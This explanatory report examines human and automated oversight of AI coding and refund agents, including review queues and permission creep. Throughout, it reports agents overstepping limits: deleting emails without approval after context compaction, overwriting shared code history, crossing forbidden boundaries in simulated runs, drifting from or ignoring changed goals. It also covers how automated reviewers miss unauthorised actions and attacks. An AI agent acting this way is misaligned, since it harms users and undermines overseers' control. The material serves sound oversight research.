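The 0.4% comes from Anthropic's March tests. Auto mode first runs a fast check that errs towards blocking. On its own, this check flagged 8.5% of safe actions and missed 6.6% of "overeager" actions, Anthropic's term for overreach. A slower check then re-examines the actions the first one flagged. It clears most of the false alarms but also lets through some real problems, so the two together blocked 0.4% of safe actions and missed 17% of overeager ones.

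The first figure is based on 10,000 actions from Anthropic employees' ordinary work, but the second is based on only 52 overeager actions. About nine of those got through, so the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The 52 came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later, so the sample leaves out overreach that nobody noticed.

Even with a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, most blocks may be mistaken. If one action in 1,000 is harmful, then among 10,000 actions the reviewer would stop about 8 of the 10 harmful ones, along with 40 safe ones. This is tolerable because after a false alarm the agent usually only has to try again. It would be a bigger problem if every block went to a person, who would soon learn to expect false alarms.

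The number of blocks is weak evidence of how much harm the reviewer prevents. Anthropic reports that about 10% of sessions at Gusto, one of its customers, included a block, and calls this evidence that auto mode is useful. But if each session had 26 actions, all of them safe, and the reviewer wrongly blocked 0.4% of them, about 10% of sessions would still include a block.

Anthropic examined the misses and found that the reviewer had usually identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. In one example, the user had said "Clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), and the reviewer treated this as permission to overwrite the project's shared history.

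### Ambiguous requests

Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested auto mode on this weakness in *Measuring the Permission Gate*. They wrote 128 requests for routine maintenance, such as cancelling old computing jobs or deleting outdated files. Each request was somewhat ambiguous, and the authorised targets sat next to similar ones that the agent wasn't supposed to touch. The agent, Claude Sonnet 4.6, attempted 253 actions that would change something, and 142 of them were unauthorised.

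| Test | Safe actions blocked | Unauthorised actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: employees' real work | 0.4% | 17% |
| Ji and colleagues: all actions | 19.8% | 81.0% |
| Ji and colleagues: only actions the reviewer checked | 31.9% | 70.3% |

Part of the 81% comes from letting the agent edit project files without review. The agent made 93 changes that way, and 51 of them were unauthorised. But the reviewer also allowed 64 of the 91 unauthorised actions it checked.

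In this test, auto mode let through 81% of the unauthorised actions and 80% of the authorised ones, so a user could infer almost nothing about whether an action was authorised from the fact that it had passed. The agent finished 32.8% of tasks safely with auto mode and 29.7% with no permission checks.

Auto mode was somewhat stricter with more sensitive targets. It missed 75% of unauthorised actions on these targets instead of 88%, but it also blocked 35% of authorised ones instead of 9%. The researchers suggest that the software could ask the user to confirm such actions instead of blocking them. That would be closer to the escalation rule, because asking a question is less disruptive than refusing a legitimate request.

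Ji and colleagues caution that their figures aren't comparable with Anthropic's 17%, because they designed their requests to be hard, while Anthropic sampled ordinary work. They tested one model in April 2026, before the changes Anthropic described in August. Another model judged which actions were authorised, and it agreed with a human checker on 44 of 50. They didn't test people on the same requests, so the results don't show that a person would have done better.

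### Judging an action by its effects

A reviewer may also misjudge a command because its effects aren't clear from its text. In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe a clean-up command that removes only temporary files in one project but deletes the source code in another. Their system runs each command in an isolated copy, reports what changed, and keeps the result only if the reviewer approves.

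They tested the new system on 682 coding tasks where carrying out a normal-looking request could do damage. Without an approval step, the agent caused harm in 19.7% of tasks. Five reviewers that read only text reduced this to between 14.8% and 18.8%, and the new system reduced it to 6.7%. One of the five was auto mode, but it was tested with a different company's models as agent and reviewer, so its result doesn't measure the product Anthropic sells.

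The extra information also cut false alarms. In a second set, each dangerous task was paired with a harmless version that had the same request and command. The researchers' own reviewer blocked 61.8% of the harmless versions without the report of effects, but only 1.0% with it. More caution alone couldn't have achieved this, because the commands in each pair were identical.

This approach works only for changes that stay inside the copy. A refund agent can't make a trial payment and take it back, but the payment service could show the reviewer the customer, the card and the amount before making the payment. The reviewer would then judge what the service was about to do instead of relying on the agent's request.

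### The comparison of flagged sessions

The tests so far used small samples or artificial tasks. Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real use. It took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety monitoring had flagged, using only those from account holders who had agreed to let it analyse their data. A model rated the harm in each session from 0 to 10 and judged how explicitly the user had asked for it.

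Harm rated 7 or above, such as deleting rows from a live database, counted as serious. Among the flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Manual approval also did worse at every other severity level Anthropic tested.

This doesn't show that auto mode caused the difference. Anthropic didn't assign people to the two modes at random, so the groups may have differed in skill, caution or the kind of work they did. People may have kept manual approval because they were working on systems where mistakes could do serious harm.

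The percentages also describe only flagged sessions. Suppose there were 10,000 sessions in each mode, and 24 in each contained serious harm. If the monitoring flagged 1,000 auto-mode sessions but only 381 manual ones, the rates would be 2.4% and 6.3%, even though the modes were equally safe. A comparison by session might also understate auto mode's benefit. Anthropic says the mode lets agents work for longer, and a longer session has more chances to go wrong.

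Anthropic doesn't report how many flagged sessions it examined, so readers can't calculate the margin of error. A trial that assigned users to the two modes at random and counted harm in all sessions would give a much clearer answer.

### Steps that should always go to a person

Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI tools, responded to Anthropic's results on his blog in August 2026. He accepts that an automated reviewer is better than asking people to approve action after action, but objects that it still missed 11% of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment. He wants more independent confirmation of the company's claims, and would rather run agents without access to data and tools that could cause serious harm.

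If the reviewer misses 17% of overreaching actions, and each miss is independent, an agent that attempts four such actions has a 53% chance of getting at least one through. A limit on what the agent can access still works after the reviewer misses one.

Anthropic said in March that auto mode was no replacement for careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure, and in August it still advised users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Its own experiment found that people catch few dangerous commands, but those testers were answering a stream of prompts, which is a different task from examining one planned change to a live database. Reducing the number of prompts may not be enough by itself, since the people in Yan's study blocked no more overreach when a filter removed some of the safe requests.

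The escalation rule shows how large a payment should be before a person checks it in addition to the software. Suppose 1% of payments are wrong, and the shop's reviewing software matches the rates from Anthropic's March tests. About 0.17% of the payments the software allows would then be wrong. If a clerk's review costs $6 and fixes 60% of those mistakes, it is worth the money for payments above roughly $5,800, compared with $1,000 without the software. If she caught only about 5% of the errors the software let through, as the testers did, the threshold would be close to $70,000.

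If the software did no better than auto mode did on ambiguous requests, its approval would barely change the odds, and the figure would stay near $1,000. The shop therefore needs to measure the software's error rates on its own refunds before raising the limit.

The software's estimates are hardest to check for very large payments, where an error costs the most. At $20,000, the threshold is an error probability of 0.05%. To be 95% confident that the true rate is lower, the shop would need to see about 6,000 such payments in a row without a mistake, and a small shop will never make that many.

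A fixed rule needs no estimate. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a platform where agents help scientists run large computing jobs. At the "approve" setting, an agent can edit files in the user's project folders without asking, but it needs confirmation for every job it submits, even if the user has turned off prompts for routine commands. However, the user can switch to an "autopilot" setting that removes all confirmations. The refund shop could send every payment above $5,000 to the clerk, whatever the software concludes, and let only a manager change that rule.

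## What happens when agents produce more than people can review?

When agents produce more than people can review, either the work waits or people check less of it. At one software company where AI helped double each developer's output, the share of code changes that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. Waiting times climb steeply as reviewers get close to their limit, even before they run out of hours.

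### A queue with one reviewer

Suppose a clerk can review μ items an hour, and agents send her λ items an hour. In the simplest queueing model, the mean time from an item's arrival to her decision is

W = 1 / (μ − λ)

The table shows the result for a clerk who can review 12 items an hour, or one every five minutes.

| Arrivals per hour | Share of time she is busy | Mean time to clear an item | Average number of items with her |
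|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 50% | 10 minutes | 1 |
| 10 | 83% | 30 minutes | 5 |
| 11.5 | 96% | 2 hours | 23 |
| 12 or more | 100% | Grows without limit | Grows without limit |

Increasing arrivals from 10 to 11.5 an hour adds 15% to the work and quadruples the delay. The queue grows even at exactly 12 arrivals an hour, because the clerk is sometimes idle and can't make up the lost time later.

The model assumes that items arrive at random, independently of one another, and that review times vary a lot around their average. If every review took exactly five minutes, the mean time at 10 arrivals an hour would be 17.5 minutes instead of 30. Agents may well lengthen delays, since they can finish several jobs together. If the same 10 items an hour came in bundles of five, the mean time would be 90 minutes. The figures are long-run averages, so a clerk who starts each morning with an empty queue would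 see shorter delays at 11.5 arrivals an hour.

The least realistic assumption is that the clerk keeps working at the same pace. People with a long queue often review faster and less well. If she cuts her reviews from five minutes to four, she can handle 15 items an hour, and at 11.5 arrivals an hour the mean time drops from two hours to 17 minutes. A manager who tracks only the queue would think the problem had gone away. But if working faster cut her detection rate from 60% to 40%, the earlier residual-error model would give about 42 wrong refunds per 1,000 instead of 33.

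### How many agents can one person supervise?

Robot researchers have a formula for this, called fan-out. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023), which describes a system for commanding robot swarms, credits it to Olsen and Goodrich:

fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

Neglect time is how long a robot can go without attention before its performance falls below an acceptable level. Interaction time is how long a person must spend on it each time it needs attention. If a coding agent can work alone for 20 minutes and then needs five minutes of its user's time, the fan-out, or the number of agents one user can handle, is 20/5 + 1 = 5. The user attends to each agent in turn, and by the time she has finished with the fifth, the first needs her again.

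Measured values vary with the task. *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014) describes a simulated search task in which the benefit of adding robots levelled off at about eight. *Plan or not* (2014) reports a fan-out of 2.30 for a rescue robot that could plan and 1.66 for one that couldn't. Fan-out is the inverse of the share of an operator's time that one robot takes up, so the robot that could plan needed 43% of its operator's time and the other needed 60%.

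A user with a fan-out of five has no spare time. If the working and interaction times vary at random, an agent that needs her waits an average of about six minutes before she gets to it. On average, only 3.2 of the five agents are working at any moment, compared with 4 if they took perfect turns.

Simultaneous failures are worse. If a service that all five agents use goes down, they all stop at once. If each takes 15 minutes to fix, the last one waits an hour before the user looks at it. Agents that share a model, a set of instructions or a database will often fail together. *Reverse to Advance* (2026) estimates that ten physical robots would keep one operator busy for 8.5% to 30.8% of the time, depending on the task, but warns that these averages put no limit on simultaneous alerts or waiting times.

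The formula also works less well for software agents than for most robots. An agent that works longer usually produces more to check. If an agent works for 200 minutes instead of 20, and its output takes 50 minutes to review instead of five, the fan-out is still five. Neglect time is also hard to measure for an agent whose mistakes don't slow it down. A drone that loses its satellite signal needs its pilot, but a refund agent that starts paying the wrong customers carries on at full speed, so its real neglect time may be much shorter than the gap between its questions.

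### A company that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed record of overload. In June 2025, the technology chief of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The researchers followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

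The company reached its target in the tenth month. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times the baseline. By then the company labelled about 90% of them as AI-authored. Some of the rise would probably have happened anyway. In their main estimate, the researchers attribute a 1.46-fold increase to adopting and using AI.

| Measure | Before | April 2026 |
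|---|---|---|
| Total pull requests | Baseline | 3.1 times baseline |
| Developers acting as reviewers | Baseline | 1.5 times baseline |
| Load per reviewer | Baseline | 2.0 times baseline |
| Reviewed by at least one human | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by an AI tool | About 19% | About 84% |
| Human review with a written comment | About 39% | About 21% |

The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, while approvals without any comment roughly doubled. The median change also grew from 35 lines to 61. Based on the queue model, delays would probably have risen sharply if people had kept up their old standards. Instead, the company let more changes through without human review. The share that no human reviewed rose from 11% to 32% while the total number of changes tripled, so the number of unreviewed changes grew roughly ninefold.

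Human review got slower where it remained. After the mandate, AI-authored pull requests took about 20% longer from first human review to merge than other pull requests of similar size by the same author in the same month. They received about 9% more human comments but went through no more rounds of revision. A reviewer who leaves no comments may still have read the change closely and found nothing to add.

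The company gave its developers unlimited use of AI tools and had many new code repositories, where the gains were largest. He and colleagues treat their productivity figures as an upper bound for the industry. The strain on reviewers may also be an upper bound, because it depends on how much extra code the tools produce.

### Why a flat revert rate doesn't prove stable quality

The share of pull requests that were merged stayed roughly flat, and so did the share that were reverts, which undo an earlier change. It is tempting to conclude that the missing human reviews weren't needed. But a revert happens only if someone notices a fault, traces it to a particular change and decides to undo that change:

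revert rate = share of faulty changes × chance that someone finds and reverts a faulty change

A 2% revert rate could mean that 4% of changes are faulty and people revert half of those, or that 8% are faulty and people revert a quarter. When fewer people read the code, they may well find fewer of its faults, so the share of changes that are faulty could plausibly rise while the share of faulty changes that people revert falls.

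Developers may also repair a fault with a new change instead of reverting the old one. The researchers estimate that, at the company's April 2026 level of AI use, bug-fix pull requests per developer had grown 2.6 times, compared with 1.8 times for all pull requests. They can't tell whether the extra fixes dealt with old bugs or new ones. In the two weeks after an AI-authored change, its author was no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature, which is some evidence against new bugs.

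Although the share of changes that were reverted didn't grow, reverts per developer rose about 1.4 times, so the company had more faulty changes to undo. Some faults, such as code that is hard to maintain, may never lead to a revert. He and colleagues conclude that quality did not drop suddenly, but they can't rule out harms that are hidden or slower to appear. The merge rate is even weaker evidence of quality, because the company had changed who decides what gets merged.

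### Does the same thing happen elsewhere?

Public code shows a similar decline in human review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined AI-related repositories from 224 organisations. Someone other than the author formally reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no trace of AI. The rate for those with traces of AI was typically about 8 percentage points lower, but this gap disappeared when the figures were weighted by contributor, which suggests that it came from a few prolific people. Among heavily automated contributors, whom the paper calls "fleet operators", the review rate fell below 30%. These contributors already worked with less review than others in early 2024, before coding agents were in use, when their rate was only about 50%.

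*On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most open-source pull requests co-written by a person and an AI were closed without explicit review. Pull requests from developers who didn't own the code they were changing went through faster and with less scrutiny than those from core members, although one would expect a project to check outsiders more carefully.

These results seem to conflict with the finding, mentioned earlier, that reviewers went through more rounds on AI-generated code. Both can be true if people review fewer of an agent's changes but spend longer on the ones they review. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* cites research in which many AI-generated pull requests got no review, automated tools did much of the reviewing on the rest, and people often steered the agent instead of judging the code independently.

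The evidence on software stability is mixed. He et al. cite their own earlier study of open-source projects that adopted Cursor, an AI coding tool, which found a short-term gain in speed and a longer-term rise in complexity. They also cite a study in which the extra code increased the maintenance burden on experienced developers, and a controlled experiment in which later developers had no more trouble extending code written with AI help than code written without it. Small experimental tasks may be easier to maintain than a company's whole codebase.

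### Managing agents at Anthropic

Anthropic's *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026, the agents that the company's employees directed interactively worked six hours for every hour the employees did. The ratio doesn't compare equal amounts of work. Diario TI's *Anthropic registra una menor proporción de contrataciones técnicas iniciales* explains that the count assumes a 40-hour week for each person and adds up the running time of all agents and subagents, excluding waits of more than 30 minutes.

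Wilmers and colleagues call human attention the bottleneck. They describe a growing amount of "meta-work", such as building tools to see what agents are doing and monitoring their progress. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* reports that meta-work rose from 10% of interactive Claude sessions in autumn 2025 to 22% in spring 2026. These shares of sessions don't show how much of the working day people spend managing agents. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*, reports that the median employee also spends 20% longer in meetings than a year earlier, partly because the company has grown.

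The study also estimates how long people would need to read everything their agents write in a week. *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* (Hochstein, 2026) lists 12 hours in marketing and communications, 26 in legal and policy, 43 in finance and accounting, and 424 in engineering and research. An engineer who did nothing else for 40 hours would read about 9% of that output. Much of what an agent writes is intermediate work, so people don't need to read every line, but someone has to decide which parts to read.

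Agents spent about 80% of the elapsed time in these sessions waiting for a person. Hochstein points out that the study doesn't discuss whether keeping agents busy matters to the business, so this waiting isn't necessarily wasteful. When people can't keep up, having agents wait is better for robustness, because an agent can't do any damage while it waits for an answer.

One Anthropic engineer compared the agents to children who ask for help with a juice box as urgently as they would with a bleeding finger. Better signals would let people review urgent items much sooner. Suppose one item in ten is urgent and the clerk with 11.5 arrivals an hour reviews those first. Urgent items then clear in about 10 minutes instead of two hours, and the others take only about 12 minutes longer. If its agents can't judge urgency, the shop would have to set priorities by its own rules, such as ranking items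 by payment size.

Anthropic's later study, *Working with AI* (2026), covers more typical users than the company's own staff. Anthropic's economists interviewed people at 58 companies that use Claude. According to Inc. Russia, the most common difficulty was the volume of AI output that people had to check, with 49 mentions, ahead of employee resistance, with 43. In about 5% of roughly 300 uses, checking cancelled out the time saved.

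At one of these companies, managers expected staff to check each automatically processed request in two minutes, but staff kept spending more than ten. At that pace, a person can check fewer than six requests an hour instead of the expected 30. Whether the extra time was wasted depends on how many more mistakes staff caught by taking it.

### Does supervising several agents wear people out?

There is good reason to expect reviewers to tire, but researchers have rarely measured this fatigue directly. Most developers surveyed by Wu and colleagues said agents had reduced their workload, yet many still found supervising them mentally demanding. Both can be true because an agent can take over the typing and leave its user with the harder work of following what it does.

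In *From One to Many* (2024), people controlled groups of small robots. Larger groups were associated with higher cognitive load and a stronger sense of flow, the feeling of being absorbed in a task. Short sessions like these can show that supervision is demanding, but not whether it wears people down over months.

*Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI*, a Financial Times column in The Straits Times, reports that during an eight-month study at a US technology company, productivity surged along with "cognitive fatigue, burnout, and weakened decision-making". The study looked at generative AI in general, so the effect of running several agents at once remains unclear. The drop in blocked commands over a session in Anthropic's experiment, described earlier, is consistent with fatigue but has other possible explanations.

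### Alerts in hospitals

Hospitals have decades of experience with software that produces more alerts than people can review carefully. Prescribing systems warn doctors about allergies, doses and drug interactions. In a 2006 review, *Overriding of drug safety alerts in computerized physician order entry*, van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of alerts. Many overrides were reasonable, because the warning didn't matter for that patient. But a doctor who has rightly dismissed many warnings may dismiss an important one without reading it.

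*Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue in a clinical decision support system* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) examined possible causes of alert fatigue among 112 primary-care clinicians. The likelihood of accepting a reminder fell by about 30% with each additional reminder during the same visit, and it also fell as the proportion of repeated reminders rose. The researchers found no effect of workload itself, and no decline over time in responses to a newly introduced alert.

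If the same holds for agents, a shop could gain more by removing pointless and repeated questions than by giving the clerk fewer cases. For example, once she has confirmed that a customer's kettle was cracked, the agent shouldn't ask about it again when it writes the email. But hospital alerts differ from approval requests in that the software itself raises the objection.

### Ways to ration review

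An organisation with too much to review can respond in several ways, each of which gives something up.

| Response | What it achieves | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Limit the agents' output | Keeps delays short and reviews thorough | Some of the work the agents could have done |
| Review in batches | Saves the time lost in switching between tasks | Prompt decisions; a repeated mistake runs for longer |
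| Sample by risk | Puts attention where errors cost most | Most of the errors in unread work |
| Add reviewers | Cuts delays without lowering standards | Money, and expertise if the new reviewers know less |
| Use automated first review | Covers far more work | Human knowledge of what went through |

#### Limiting output

When agents produce work almost as fast as people can review it, a small cut in output can greatly reduce delays. If the shop slows its agents from 11.5 items an hour to 10, it loses 13% of the output but cuts the mean time to clear an item by three quarters. The simplest limit is a cap on unfinished reviews. When ten refunds are waiting, the agent stops preparing new ones until the clerk catches up. Customers still have to wait, but the clerk is no longer under pressure to hurry through a growing pile.

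#### Batching

If the clerk spends two of her five minutes per refund reopening the refund policy and recalling how split parcels work, she could review all the split-parcel refunds together and spend only a little over three minutes on each. Her capacity would rise from 12 an hour to almost 20. But if she does this every four hours, a refund waits two hours on average before she starts, and an agent that begins overpaying at nine can continue until one o'clock. Batching suits payments that the shop can hold until she has reviewed them.

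#### Sampling by risk

Suppose agents produce 40 refunds an hour and the clerk can review only 12. She reads the 8 riskiest and a random 4 of the other 32. If the risky group contains 70% of the errors and she notices 60% of the errors she sees, she catches about 44% of all errors. If she chose all 12 at random, she would catch 18%. She could also skim all 40 at 90 seconds each, but she would catch more that way only if she still noticed more than 44% of errors at that speed.

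The gain depends on how well the risk ranking predicts errors. If the riskiest 8 contain only their proportional share of the errors, the method does no better than chance. The shop can check this by comparing the error rate in the riskiest 8 with the rate in the random part of the sample.

#### Adding reviewers

Adding a second clerk to the queue cuts the mean time at 11.5 arrivals an hour from two hours to about six and a half minutes. Each clerk then has nothing to review about half the time, which the shop may find hard to justify until the next holiday sale. The clerks could spend that time on other work that they can drop when the queue grows.

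Skilled reviewers are also scarce. The Straits Times column mentions reports that Amazon requires senior engineers to sign off on AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level colleagues. This may improve each review, but it sends more work to a smaller group of people.

#### Automated first review

The company in He and colleagues' study kept up by using automated review. The main weakness of this approach is the software's error rate, which varied enormously between the tests of auto mode described earlier. Automated review also saves human time only if it reduces the number of items people have to review. Suppose the software comments on every item, but the clerk still reviews them all and spends an extra minute on each checking the comments. Each review now takes her six minutes, so she can handle only 10 an hour. If 10 items arrive each hour, the queue, which previously took 30 minutes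 to clear an item, would grow without limit.

This extra work is common. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 89% of the developers surveyed checked whether AI comments on the pull requests they reviewed were valid. Only 25% used AI to choose which parts of a change to look at, and 13% used it to choose which pull requests to look at. The survey provides no evidence that AI review removes the difficulty of handling more code. Interviews suggest that teams turn to AI review because they are already overloaded, which would explain why overload and AI review occur together.

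He and colleagues recommend that companies with a target for output also set targets for how much work people review and how thoroughly. They also advise companies to decide in advance which changes can go ahead without a human, and to keep track of the code that people no longer read. For the refund shop, this means choosing before the holiday sale which payments can go out without the clerk's review and which must wait for her, however long the queue gets.

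## Does oversight weaken as agents, tasks and reviewers change?

A check that catches most errors at first may miss them months later, even if the reviewer's workload hasn't grown. The agent can lose an instruction during a long job or make different mistakes after a model update, users can give it wider permissions, and reviewers can lose the habits or skills they need. Experiments show clearly that agents lose instructions. The evidence that reviewers lose skills is more limited, and most of it comes from work other than supervising agents.

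### Instructions lost in long jobs

A language model can read only a limited amount of text at once. When a long job approaches that limit, the agent's software usually replaces the earlier conversation with a summary, a step called compaction. The summary normally covers the task and the progress so far, but it can leave out a rule such as "don't delete anything until I confirm".

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, tested this with an agent that could read and delete emails. The user asked it to suggest deletions but not to delete anything until told to. In 100 sessions, the agent never deleted anything before compaction. Afterwards, the user sent a message such as "continue", and the agent deleted emails without approval in 30 sessions. The compaction summary kept the user's instruction in only 25 of the 100 sessions. The agent deleted emails in 2 of those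 25 sessions and in 28 of the other 75. When the user repeated the instruction after compaction, the number of sessions with deletions fell from 30 to 13.

In a broader test, the researchers inserted instructions into long conversations, and the summaries kept 17% of them on average. GPT-5.4-mini did best, but its rate ranged from 6.7% to 98% depending on the setting. Summaries of shorter conversations kept more. The researchers didn't test the largest flagship models, and they built many of the conversations by joining shorter ones, which may have made the instructions look less relevant. But when they used 126 instructions from real coding tasks, no method kept more than 28.6%.

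Wang and colleagues also tried a simple remedy in which a small model reads each user message, copies any lasting instruction into a separate list, and adds the list to every summary. This kept more than 90% of the instructions, and agents then chose the permitted option in 93% to 96% of tests.

Losing a limit does harm only if the agent can cross it. Ying, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Missing Boundary*, varied these two conditions separately in 1,800 simulated runs with five recent models, including GPT-5.6 Luna. The tasks were legitimate, nobody tried to trick the agent, and it could always finish by permitted means. When the agent had lost its limits and a forbidden action was available, it crossed a limit in 55% of runs in one set of tasks and 62% in another. The rate fell to zero when the researchers restored the limits. In a separate comparison, agents crossed a limit in 87% of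 runs with summaries that omitted the limits and in none with summaries that kept them.

The researchers removed the limits on purpose, so the 87% doesn't show how often this happens in practice. To estimate that, a shop would have to multiply three probabilities:

P(violation) = P(limit lost) × P(forbidden action available) × P(agent takes it)

The second probability applies to jobs where the agent has lost the limit, and the third to jobs where it has also found a forbidden action it can take. If summaries omit a limit in 20% of long jobs, a forbidden action is available in half of those, and the agent takes it 60% of the time, then 6% of long jobs end in a violation. Removing an unneeded tool reduces the second probability to zero, even if the summary omits the limit.

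Agents also follow some instructions less reliably as a conversation grows. *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (2026) found that agents increasingly broke prohibitions but kept meeting requirements. Three models broke a ban on bullet points more often as the conversation got longer, while Gemma 4 31B always obeyed it. A shop that audits only what the agent must do could miss such violations. The refund agent might still put an order number in every email after it has begun to ignore a ban on refunds to other cards.

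### Goals that shift under pressure

An agent can also drift from its goal while the instruction is still in its context. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, had agents manage an investment portfolio with one goal, either high profits or low carbon emissions. They then gave the agents news items and emails that supported the opposite goal but didn't order them to change. The drift score was the share of the budget an agent invested according to its goal without this pressure, minus the share under pressure. An agent that went from 80% to 60% would score 0.2.

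All four models, which dated from 2024, drifted to some degree. When the prompt simply stated the profit goal, scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93. A prompt that called profit the "one and only goal" reduced drift significantly. The best agent, based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens (short pieces of text) in the hardest setting.

Newer models resist this pressure much better. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with models that included GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. All except the older GPT-4o-mini showed almost no drift over 30 rounds. But when the newer models took over a portfolio that GPT-4o-mini had already moved away from the original goal, many continued in the wrong direction. Only GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.1 consistently returned to the original goal.

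In a harder version, some models invested new money correctly but didn't sell the unsuitable shares they had inherited. A refund agent could make a similar mistake if it took over a customer's case from a weaker model and treated earlier overpayments as normal practice. Switching to a better model partway through a job therefore doesn't necessarily remove the effects of earlier mistakes.

The researchers also changed the goal in the agent's standing instructions after 15 rounds. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing the old goal. A manager who lowers the refund limit at noon may therefore need to start a new session instead of editing the old one's instructions. These results come from only ten runs per condition. Similar tests in a simulated emergency room suggested that the effect of an inherited record depends heavily on the setting.

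*Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026) found a similar pattern in coding, where three models tended to break instructions more often over time, particularly under pressure. They broke instructions that conflicted with security or privacy more readily than instructions that supported those values. A test at the start of a job can miss this kind of change.

### Damage that builds up in documents

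Errors can accumulate in a document even when every step begins with clear instructions. Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, measured this with reversible edits. For example, a model splits an accounting ledger into one file per expense category and then merges the files again. The merged ledger should match the original, so any difference in content is damage.

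The researchers had 19 models edit documents from 52 fields, 20 times in a row. Each edit took place in a fresh session, so the models had no earlier instructions to forget. The three best models (Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT 5.4) damaged an average of 25% of the content by the end. GPT-4o preserved 14.7%, while GPT 5.4, released 16 months later, preserved 71.5%. Newer models may do better still. Results also varied by field, and 17 of the 19 models edited Python code with almost no loss.

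About 80% of the damage came suddenly, when a single pair of edits lowered a document's score by at least ten points out of 100. Even Gemini 3.1 Pro had at least one such drop in 38% of its runs. A reviewer who finds no problems in the first few edits therefore can't assume that the rest will be sound. After two edits, GPT 5 and Kimi K2.5 had preserved almost the same amount, 91.5% and 91.1%, but after 20 edits the figures were 48.3% and 64.1%.

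Microsoft's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* describes the test as a deliberate stress test. It allowed little human checking between steps and left out verification procedures that many products have. When the researchers gave four models basic tools for running code and editing files, the damage increased by an average of six points.

A refund shop that lets an agent maintain its price list could keep a trusted copy and compare every new version with it. Comparing only the last two versions would show what the latest edit changed, but not damage already present in both.

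### New models and new inputs

A better model can make a reviewer's usual check less useful. Laban and colleagues found that weaker models mostly deleted content, while the best models mostly altered it. A clerk who checks a price list by counting its rows will notice if a weaker model drops ten products, but not if a better model swaps two prices.

Suppose an update lowers the agent's error rate from 5% to 3%, but the remaining errors are subtler and the clerk's detection rate falls from 60% to 20%. In the residual-error model, with the repair and false-alarm values used earlier, the share of refunds that are wrong after review would rise from 3.25% to 3.4%, even though the agent makes fewer errors.

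An update to an automated reviewer can also introduce new misses. Apollo Research, a UK company that tests AI safety, attacked Claude Code's auto mode before and after Anthropic strengthened it, using some attacks that the developers had never seen. Among these unseen attacks, the new version caught about half of the ones the old version had missed, but missed about 2% of the ones it had caught. If the old version had missed 120 of 1,000 such attacks, the new one would catch about 60 of those 120 but miss about 18 that the old one had caught. The update is a clear improvement overall, but a team that relied on the old version to stop those 18 attacks would now be exposed to them.

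An AI workflow can start making different errors when it receives a new kind of input, even if the workflow itself hasn't been updated. *Not as Sweet by Another Name* (2026) found that AI document workflows gave different results when the same document arrived in a different file format. Converting documents to a format that had proved stable reduced these errors by 18% to 49%, depending on the measure. Running a workflow three times and taking the majority answer doesn't solve the problem if the format causes the same mistake every time. The refund shop could have this problem if a delivery company starts sending its damage reports as scans.

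### How permissions widen

People tend to give an agent more freedom as they get used to it. In Anthropic's February 2026 study, new users of Claude Code let it run without manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, according to jc-aiwiki's *Measuring agent autonomy*, an online summary of the study.

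Growing trust is only one possible reason. Claude Code asks for approval by default, so some people may have wanted fewer prompts from the start and taken a while to change the setting. The approval figures also cover only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions by February had averaged almost five a day. Such heavy users may have differed from the others all along.

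Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had created a standing rule that lets certain shell commands run without asking for permission. That share was growing by about one percentage point a week. Some of this growth is expected, because a user who creates one rule is counted until she removes it.

Many of the rules are very broad. Anthropic reports that 5% of users allow any shell command and another 43% allow any program in a language such as Python, which is much the same in practice. It doesn't make clear whether these are percentages of all users or only of those with a rule, so between 24% and 48% of users had allowed almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission checks.

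### Better monitoring or less checking?

Experienced users may have found a better way to supervise, which is to watch the agent and step in when necessary. The rise in interruptions and the survey by Wu and colleagues both fit this reading. Someone who knows where an agent tends to fail can reasonably ignore routine steps.

The same figures could also mean that people check less. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* points out that experienced users grant much more freedom but don't intervene much more often. Interruptions may replace refusals that no longer happen. Suppose a turn brings five permission prompts and the user has a 3% chance of refusing each one, independently of the others. In 14% of turns, she would refuse at least one prompt. If she switches to automatic approval, those refusals disappear, and a rise in interruptions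 from 5% to 9% of turns wouldn't make up for them.

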